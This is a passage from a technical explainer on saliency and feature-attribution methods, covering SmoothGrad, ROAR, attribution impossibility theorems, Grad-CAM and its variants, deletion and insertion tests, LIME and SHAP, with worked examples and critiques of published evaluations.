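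In the running example at (2, 0.5) with σ = 1, a noisy copy has a nonzero gradient only if its two inputs sum to less than 1, so the two noise values must sum to less than −1.5. The sum of the noise values has a standard deviation of √2, so this happens for about 14% of the copies. Those copies have a gradient of (1, 1), and averaging over all copies gives a SmoothGrad result of about (0.14, 0.14).

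With enough copies, this average is the gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at each point is the average output over noisy copies of that point. SmoothGrad therefore still measures sensitivity, but over a neighbourhood. It scores x1 and x2 equally because the function responds equally to both, whereas integrated gradients assigns x1 four times as much of the output as x2. SmoothGrad's scores also need not add up to any particular value. Here they total about 0.29, while the output is 1.

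The noise level sets the size of the neighbourhood. In the example, σ = 0.5 gives about 0.02 for each input and σ = 2 gives about 0.30. No single setting is correct, because each describes the function on a different scale. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10–20% of the range of input values gave the best maps, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. A clean map is a weak reason to choose a setting, since guided backpropagation also gives clean maps.

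Noise can also push pixels outside the range of valid values, where the network has no training data. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2, half of the noisy copies of a black pixel fall below 0, but only about 1% of the copies of a mid-grey pixel fall outside the range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these samples leave noise in the map that more averaging cannot remove. It estimates the share of such noise at up to 12.6% and adapts the sampling to reduce it. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the model's weights instead of the input, and FusionGrad, which adds it to both.

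### Averaging squares instead of gradients

SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient entry before averaging over the noisy copies. VarGrad takes the variance of each entry across those copies. The two are closely related, since the average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average.

Suppose one pixel has derivatives of 1, −1, 1 and −1 in four noisy copies, and another has 0.5 in all four. SmoothGrad gives the two pixels scores of 0 and 0.5, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 1 and 0.25, and VarGrad gives 1 and 0. The squared and variance versions favour pixels whose derivatives fluctuate, although SmoothGrad was designed to suppress those fluctuations. In a linear model, the gradient is the same at every input, so VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, however important the feature is.

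### Removing pixels and retraining

Despite this oddity, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were by far the best methods in remove and retrain (ROAR), an influential test from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018). The DiffROAR measure that Shah and colleagues used is based on ROAR.

To show how much retraining matters, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so those images still contained most of the information.

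ROAR used a 50-layer residual network to compute a map for every training and test image. It then replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images and averaged their test accuracy. The better the ranking, the lower this accuracy should be. The experiment covered 18 versions of the methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101. Two controls, a random ranking and the Sobel edge detector, did not use the model.

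| Ranking | ImageNet accuracy after removing the top 90% |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad applied to integrated gradients | 25.25% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |

When 90% of pixels were removed, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, and SmoothGrad did worse still. On Food 101, removing the pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest reduced accuracy only from 84.54% to 83.14%, while accuracy fell to 78.36% with the plain gradient and 68.37% with random removal. When 10% of pixels were removed, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets, although the paper's text says otherwise.

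Part of the reason is that Hooker and colleagues ranked the basic methods' scores from most positive to most negative, so removing the top 90% kept the pixels with the largest negative scores. When they squared the scores first, which ranks pixels by size alone, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. Signed ranking therefore partly explains the plain gradient's failure in the table, and most saliency maps drop the signs. But squaring alone still did much worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels, and left the explanation to future work.

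Other studies confirmed the weak results for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that the method did poorly even though it satisfies completeness and sensitivity. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients had been removed.

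### What remove-and-retrain measures

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, left ROAR out of their benchmark because they believe it tests the data more than the model. The retrained network can use parts of the image that the original ignored. For example, if a classifier recognises a bird by its beak and a map correctly highlights the beak, a network retrained without the beak can learn to use the wings, and accuracy will hardly fall. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, as when a map covers a bird so exactly that removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. *GANMEX* likewise describes ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

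Hooker and colleagues anticipated the first objection. They accept that accuracy may stay high because other pixels carry the same information, but argue that when it falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. A good result in ROAR is therefore more meaningful than a bad one.

A good ROAR score could also come from the blurriness of a map. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed maps without using the model or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, but it often improved the ROAR scores. They traced the improvement to a bias toward blurry masks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. Earlier, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, smoothing the maps from the paper's own method had the same effect and brought them level with the best in the comparison.

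The preference probably arises because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from those around them, but not a missing region the size of a bird's head. This may explain some of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since they removed whole objects. How much it explains is unclear because the random control also removes scattered pixels, so comparing against it does not separate the effect of a mask's shape from the effect of which region is removed. A fairer control would remove compact regions chosen at random.

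### The impossibility theorem

ROAR tests whether highly scored features are informative. Users often have more specific questions, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at answering such questions.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, a feature's score depends only on the function of that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties. In the theorem's setting, a user sees the scores for an input x and wants to know how the output would behave if feature j moved by up to δ in either direction.

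The first assumption is that feature j can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range within ±δ of that value. The second is that the model class is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

Two models with one feature each show why the theorem holds. Let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and δ 0.2. Model P is f(x) = x. Model Q rises from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at the input. By completeness, the feature's score must equal the difference in output between the input and the baseline, which is 1 for both models. But raising x slightly from the input raises the output of P and lowers the output of Q, so no rule based on the score can distinguish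 them. With more features, P and Q can ignore all but one, and linearity reduces the problem to this case.

Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has, such as rising or falling. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and q the lowest over all models with the second. The theorem states that p + q ≤ 1. A coin toss, which ignores the scores, already reaches this limit, with p = q = 0.5.

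A positive score therefore does not show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not show that the output does not depend on the feature. In the running example, integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 0.8 at (2, 0.5), although small changes to x1 do not affect the output there. The plain gradient correctly gives x1 a score of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always detect whether the output responds to a feature if the changes are small enough, whereas complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing.

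Because p and q are worst cases, a few contrived models could account for the result. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages over simple models of the form f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. With n = 2, an input of 1, and baseline values that average 0 and whose squares average 0.75, the slope at the input is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.25a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which holds for about 31% of the models.

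They then tested ten trained networks for each of eight datasets of tables and images. For 20 test inputs, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting which features the output responded to. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (covered in a later section) could do better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result may have little bearing on ordinary use of heatmaps, because the test changed single pixels, while people usually read a heatmap by its regions.

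### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows how little a user can conclude from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as those from integrated gradients do. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

It does not apply to linear models, where most attribution methods recover the model correctly, or to methods that are not complete, such as SmoothGrad. It also does not rule out that training produces only models for which the scores are informative, though the experiments give little support for this. A user who instead wants to divide the difference between two outputs among the features can use complete scores to do so.

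Related theorems rule out other combinations of properties for some models. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both show users how to change the input to get the output they want and vary continuously with the input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when models are trained on strongly correlated features, no feature ranking from a single model can be faithful to that model, stable under retraining and free of ties. Its empirical evidence comes from SHAP, where retraining with a different random seed changed the most important feature in 68% of 77 public datasets.

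*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies more directly to Bilodeau and colleagues. It points out that their theorem relies on complex models, and proves that attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Scoring groups of features together solves the problem in the setting the paper studies. The paper also criticises the earlier work for offering no clear way forward, which is not quite fair, because Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the question precisely and then query the model many times. For instance, a user can change an applicant's income and run the model again to find out whether a higher income would help.

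## Grad-CAM: gradients taken at an inner layer

Grad-CAM differentiates the class score of an image classifier with respect to the activations of the last convolutional layer, rather than the input pixels. This produces a coarse map of image regions, which usually changes more with the chosen class than a pixel-level map does. Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), an earlier method that works only for networks that end in global average pooling followed by a single linear layer.

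### Class activation mapping

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, called a channel or feature map, which records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that reduce each channel of the last convolutional layer to its average, a step called global average pooling. A single output layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages:

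S = Σ over k of w_k · (1/Z) · Σ over i, j of A_k(i, j)

Here A_k(i, j) is the activation of channel k at cell (i, j), Z is the number of cells, and w_k is the weight of channel k for the class. The sums can change places, so the score is also the average over all cells of

M(i, j) = Σ over k of w_k · A_k(i, j)

This grid M is the class activation map. Apart from the constant factor 1/Z, each cell equals what that position added to the score. The software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph for display.

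Many classifiers of the time ended in fully connected layers instead. Zhou and colleagues removed these from three well-known networks, added a convolutional layer, the pooling step and a new output layer, and trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They reported a 1–2% drop in classification performance in most cases, which matches the rise in error when a network has five guesses. With one guess, the error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet, and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though two extra convolutional layers brought AlexNet's error down to 44.9%.

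In return, the maps located objects better than plain gradients did. On the ImageNet test images, the altered GoogLeNet had a localisation error of 42.9% with five guesses, compared with 46.4% for the method of Simonyan and colleagues. A hand-tuned rule for choosing boxes reduced the altered GoogLeNet's error to 37.1%.

### The steps of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights of the output layer with averaged gradients, which exist however the network ends. Their method has five steps:

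1. Run the image through the network and keep the channels A_k of the last convolutional layer.
2. Run the backward pass from the logit y of the chosen class, but only as far as that layer. This gives the derivative ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) for every cell of every channel.
3. Average the derivatives in each channel to get its weight: α_k = (1/Z) · Σ over i, j of ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).
4. Add up the weighted channels and apply ReLU: L = ReLU(Σ over k of α_k · A_k).
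5. Enlarge L to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because later layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but fully connected layers do not preserve information about position. Maps from shallower layers distinguished less well between classes.

Suppose the last layer has two channels of 2 by 2 cells. The first channel has a 1 at the top left, the second has a 2 at the bottom right, and all other cells are zero. If the channel weights are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum is 0.5 at the top left and −0.5 at the bottom right. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the final map is 0.5 at the top left and zero elsewhere.

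Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU to keep only the evidence for the class, since negative cells probably belong to other objects. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately. But ReLU also hides evidence against the class. If the derivatives in the example are constant within each channel, the two active cells shift the score by 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel out. The map still shows a bright top left corner, as it might for a confident prediction.

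Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients to show what counts against a class. In the example map, only the bottom right then remains, with a value of 0.5. They call this a counterfactual explanation because removing what is in that region should make the network more confident in the class.

In a network built for CAM, the derivative is w_k/Z at every cell of channel k, so averaging doesn't change it and Grad-CAM gives the CAM map up to a constant factor. Other networks have to be rebuilt and retrained for CAM, but not for Grad-CAM. On an unaltered VGG-16, Grad-CAM's localisation error was 56.5% with one guess and 46.4% with five, while CAM's on the altered version was 57.2% and 45.1%. The two methods locate objects about equally well, but the unaltered network classifies more accurately.

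Grad-CAM can also use the gradient of an output other than a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues differentiated the log probability of a caption and the score of an answer to a question about a picture. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

### Coarse maps and Guided Grad-CAM

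The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. Enlarging the Grad-CAM map makes it look smooth but adds no detail. Each activation also depends on a wider area than its own patch, because every convolutional layer combines neighbouring cells.

This resolution can be too low to explain a mistake. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, built a small convolutional network that recognises 38 hand signs. For five misclassified photographs, they compared the Grad-CAM map for the correct sign with the map for the sign the network predicted, and both maps covered the same hand each time. One of the most common confusions was between two signs with a similar fist and thumb, and a 14 by 14 grid is too coarse to show the difference between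 them.

Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. In an image of a cat and a dog, the result for the class "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog. But the detail comes from guided backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM failed the randomisation tests that Grad-CAM passed, so visible stripes are weak evidence that the network used them.

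### What people learned from the maps

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Guided Grad-CAM with 43 online workers. They made maps for one of the two kinds of object in a photograph and asked the workers which one each map depicted. The workers were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the Guided Grad-CAM maps helped only modestly.

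In a second test, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 with maps from the less accurate AlexNet, for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive values favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Workers could thus tell from the maps alone which network was better. They did almost as well with guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the class and so do not explain the network's individual predictions.

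Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find gender bias in a network trained to tell doctors from nurses. The network reached only 82% accuracy on test images, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training images, which came from an image search, and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. This is a sound use of a heatmap because they could confirm the suspected fault without relying on the map.

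Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to practically zero. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still marked them correctly, which the researchers count as robustness. But this also means that the map for a class looks much the same whether the class's probability is high or close to zero, so users need to see the probability as well.

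### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the averaging in step 3. A single weight per channel can make the whole channel stronger or weaker, or reverse its sign, but cannot treat one cell differently from another. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding up the channels:

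H(i, j) = Σ over k of ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j)

The two methods can give completely different results. The next table uses the same activations as before, with derivatives that again average 0.5 and −0.25 but differ between cells.

| Cell | Channel 1: activation, derivative | Channel 2: activation, derivative | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 0 | 0, −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top right | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
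| Bottom left | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a single fully connected layer follows these channels, with a separate weight for every cell. The derivatives are then that layer's weights, and the score without the bias is 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. All of the score comes from the bottom right, but Grad-CAM highlights only the top left, which contributed nothing.

For networks that end this way, Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly which positions raised the score. This follows because the products in HiResCAM are the same ones that the output layer adds up. These positions are cells of the last convolutional layer, so HiResCAM does not identify individual pixels any better than Grad-CAM does.

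The objection does not apply to every network. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last layer of networks built for CAM, such as residual networks, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. For a network with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee. HiResCAM is gradient times input applied at an inner layer, so saturation in the layers above can make its maps misleading too.

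To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin therefore had to build versions of a residual network and a DenseNet without the pooling step. They used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with outlines of 20 kinds of object. They report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the model used was always zero, but this follows from the proof and is not separate evidence, because they calculated those locations with the same products as HiResCAM. In the residual network, Grad-CAM's error ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

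They also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers and collected five answers to each question. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM map larger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map larger in 14%. For potted plants, the figures were 22% and 68%. In one photograph of a potted plant, Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also relied on other parts of the scene.

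The difference could mislead a doctor. Draelos and Carin found chest CT scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) compares the methods on such scans, using a version of Grad-CAM that averages the gradients over height, width and depth.

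### Agreement with an expert's region

A common way to test a heatmap is to measure how well it matches an object's outline or a region marked by an expert. The usual score is intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. In the experiments by Draelos and Carin, Grad-CAM scored higher than HiResCAM on this measure (31.8% to 29.1% for the residual network and 29.4% to 28.9% for the DenseNet), although HiResCAM was the method with a proof of faithfulness for these networks.

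Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap should never be used to test an explanation. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks and gets a low overlap score, while a less faithful map that spreads onto the train scores higher. But when a map is known to be faithful, low overlap suggests that the model relies on the background.

Innani, You and colleagues (2026) give the two properties separate names in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. An explanation has causal validity if changing the highlighted region changes the model's prediction. It has causability if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding, which they assess by whether experts agree with the explanation. A map that highlights the edge of a slide has low causability, but it may correctly show that the model depends on the edge. Innani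 and colleagues argue that clinical trust requires both.

The chest CT study derives "allowed regions" for each abnormality by combining organ outlines with labels for the abnormality's location. Comparing a map with these regions can show whether a model uses the right organ, but only if the map is faithful. If a Grad-CAM map highlights the heart when it is outside the allowed region, the error could come from either the model or the map.

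Kibria and Lafond (2026) measured both properties in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, which compares two ways of training a bird classifier. They made the maps with two methods based on attention weights, one of which also uses gradients. They measured agreement by calculating the share of the total score that fell on the background and how strongly the maps emphasised marked parts, such as the beak. They measured faithfulness by masking the highlighted patches and recording how far the model's confidence fell.

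The network first trained to write captions had less of its score on the background. Its confidence also fell more when the highlighted regions were removed. This larger drop makes the first result more credible because it shows that those regions mattered to the prediction.

### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, noted that averaging also gives more weight to patterns that cover more cells. In their example, three channels have 80 cells each, and their patterns cover 15, 4 and 2 cells. The activations and derivatives are 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. The Grad-CAM weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the largest pattern counts 7.5 times as much as the smallest. If the patterns belong to three dogs in one photograph, the smallest dog almost disappears from the map.

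Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive derivatives:

w_k = Σ over i, j of a_k(i, j) · ReLU(∂Y/∂A_k(i, j)), where Y = exp(y)

In the illustration, Chattopadhyay and colleagues set each a_k to 1 divided by the number of active cells, so all three channels get a weight of 1. Their general formula calculates a_k from second and third derivatives. In a ReLU network, it simplifies to 1 / (2 + g · ΣA), where g is the derivative of the logit at the cell and ΣA is the sum of the channel's activations. This gives the three channels weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, apart from a common factor. The general formula therefore reduces the imbalance, but the largest pattern still counts about 1.8 times as much as the smallest.

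Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM++ covered whole objects better than Grad-CAM, was more faithful to the model and led users to trust the model more. More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. Later evidence on faithfulness is mixed.

### Deletion and insertion tests

In an early check of faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and measured how the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM map was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

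Deletion and insertion tests, which Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues popularised, extend this idea to a whole ranking. A deletion test removes the highest-scored parts of the image first and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence falls quickly and the area under the confidence curve is small. For example, if confidence falls steadily from 1 to 0.2 when half the image is gone, and then to 0, the area is 0.35. If confidence is still 0.8 at the halfway point, the area is 0.65. An insertion test starts from a blurred or empty image and restores the highest-scored parts first, so a larger area is better. Unlike remove-and-retrain tests, both leave the model unchanged.

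Ahmed and Syfullah used these tests to compare Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 photographs of hand signs, with a blurred copy as the replacement.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Both methods clearly beat the random ranking, but Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM even though its maps looked sharper. The Grad-CAM++ maps were confined to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network used evidence from the whole hand, so the broader maps described the network more accurately.

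They also multiplied each photograph by its map, a test from the Grad-CAM++ paper, and the network's confidence fell by an average of 97.4% with Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% with Grad-CAM. This comparison is less convincing because a larger map leaves more of the photograph visible, whether or not it is more faithful. Deletion and insertion are better evidence here because they depend only on the order of the scores. The study covers only one small network and one kind of image, in which a single hand matters, whereas Grad-CAM++ was designed for photographs with several objects.

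How a test removes part of an image can also affect the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied seven saliency methods to a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, and also used attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's computation. The next table gives the deletion results for three of the methods and a random ranking, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights from all layers with their gradients.

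| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method looks about as bad as a random ranking. Black was far outside the scans' range of pixel values, so the patches probably disrupted the model wherever they were placed. Attention masking avoids this problem and separates the methods from the random ranking much more clearly, but it works only for transformers. Kibria and Lafond reduced the problem by filling the masked patches with the median pixel value of the training images.

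Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement, but the table only partly supports this. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap the top two places, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The more reliable finding is that the choice of replacement can hide the difference between a useful map and a random one.

HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in all four columns. The proof by Draelos and Carin covers only convolutional networks with one fully connected layer at the end, so this result does not contradict it. But the result means that HiResCAM is not automatically more faithful for other architectures.

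Much of Grad-CAM's advantage seems to come from its use of the class. Poolpol and colleagues made a class-independent version by averaging the maps for the three classes, using absolute gradients. Under attention masking, this version's deletion result was 0.475, close to the random ranking's 0.512. The averaged version of HiResCAM had 0.421, almost the same as the original HiResCAM.

The classifier's accuracy was only 57%, and Poolpol and colleagues caution that stronger models might give a different ranking. Their study also shows why a plausible map is not enough. All the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in their example of a malignant tumour, but across the test scans the methods' deletion results under attention masking ranged from 0.336 for Grad-CAM to 0.417 for HiResCAM.

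## Explanations that only query the model: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

All the methods so far need derivatives or activations from inside the model. Someone who can reach a model only through a web service has neither, but can still send it altered inputs and compare the outputs. Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and RISE all work this way. They remove features, usually by replacing them with something neutral. For the running example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), with the input (2, 0.5) and the baseline (0, 0), they have only four outputs to work with:

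| Features kept | Input to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 0.5) | 1 |
| x1 only | (2, 0) | 1 |
| x2 only | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and scores it by how far the output falls. Removing x1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and removing x2 leaves it at 1, so the scores are (0.5, 0). These scores add up to 0.5, but the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, so occlusion does not satisfy completeness.

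For photographs, Zeiler and Fergus used the sliding grey patch described in the first section. A 16 × 16 pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time has 27 × 27 = 729 positions on a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, and each position takes one query. A smaller patch gives a finer map but may hide too little to change the score.

Occlusion has its own form of saturation. At the input (2, 2), removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero, even though removing both would lower the output to 0. Similarly, if a classifier can recognise a dog by either its ears or its muzzle, both may get low scores in the map. The other three methods reduce this problem by removing several features at once.

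### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented it as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default procedure for images:

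1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. There are often about 100.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the image. In each copy, keep every superpixel with probability 1/2 and fill the others with their own average colour.
3. Query the model for the class score y of each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight π = exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D is 1 minus the square root of the share of superpixels kept and ν is 0.25. Copies closer to the original count for more.
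5. Record the superpixels kept in each copy as a list z of zeros and ones, and find the coefficients β that minimise Σ π · (y − β · z)² + λ‖β‖². The last term is a small penalty on large coefficients.
6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

The weights in step 4 can change the scores substantially. If the four combinations in the running example count equally, the best linear fit is 0.125 + 0.75·z1 + 0.25·z2, so the scores are (0.75, 0.25). With the default weights, a copy that lacks one feature has a weight of 0.50, but the empty input, which lacks both, has a weight of only 0.0003 and barely affects the fit. Apart from the effect of the penalty, the scores are then (0.5, 0), the same as occlusion. The weights matter less with 100 superpixels, because nearly every copy keeps between 40 and 60 of them, so the weights differ by a factor of only about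 two.

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows. (Their guarantee requires far more than 1,000 copies, since the number grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels.) If all copies count equally, the coefficient of superpixel j settles at

2 · (average output when superpixel j is kept − average output overall)

For x1 in the running example, this is 2 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.75. A superpixel with a uniform colour scores zero however much the model relies on it, because filling it with its average colour changes nothing.

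For a linear model with black as the fill colour, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel equals gradient times input, summed over that superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui also found in experiments that, for sufficiently smooth models, LIME gives similar results to integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. In the running example, LIME gives (0.75, 0.25) and integrated gradients gives (0.8, 0.2).

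LIME's explanation describes the linear model, so it is useful only if that model's predictions are close to the original's. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares LIME with Grad-CAM and a masking method, treats this closeness as a condition for using the coefficients. In the running example with equal weights, the fit explains 91% of the variance in the outputs, but each of its four predictions is off by 0.125. Parameter choices also matter for tabular data. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient when the model being explained is linear, but that poor settings can make LIME miss important features.

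### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's gain among its members. For a model, they add the features to the baseline one at a time, record how much each addition changes the output, and average over all possible orders. In the running example, the two orders give (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so the Shapley values are (0.75, 0.25). In general, the score of feature i is

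φ_i = Σ over S of [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

where n is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when the model receives only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, in 2017. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022), they proved that only Shapley values combine local accuracy (another name for completeness), missingness (an absent feature scores zero) and consistency (a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more).

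An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features. There are 128 subsets for seven features, about a million for 20, and about 10³⁰ for 100 superpixels. KernelSHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but gives a copy that keeps s of the n features the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of n. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or n, so the fit must match the outputs for the baseline and the full input exactly. In the running example, the two coefficients must therefore add up to 1. The other two outputs, 1 and 0.5, count equally, and the closest pair of coefficients that adds up to 1 is (0.75, 0.25).

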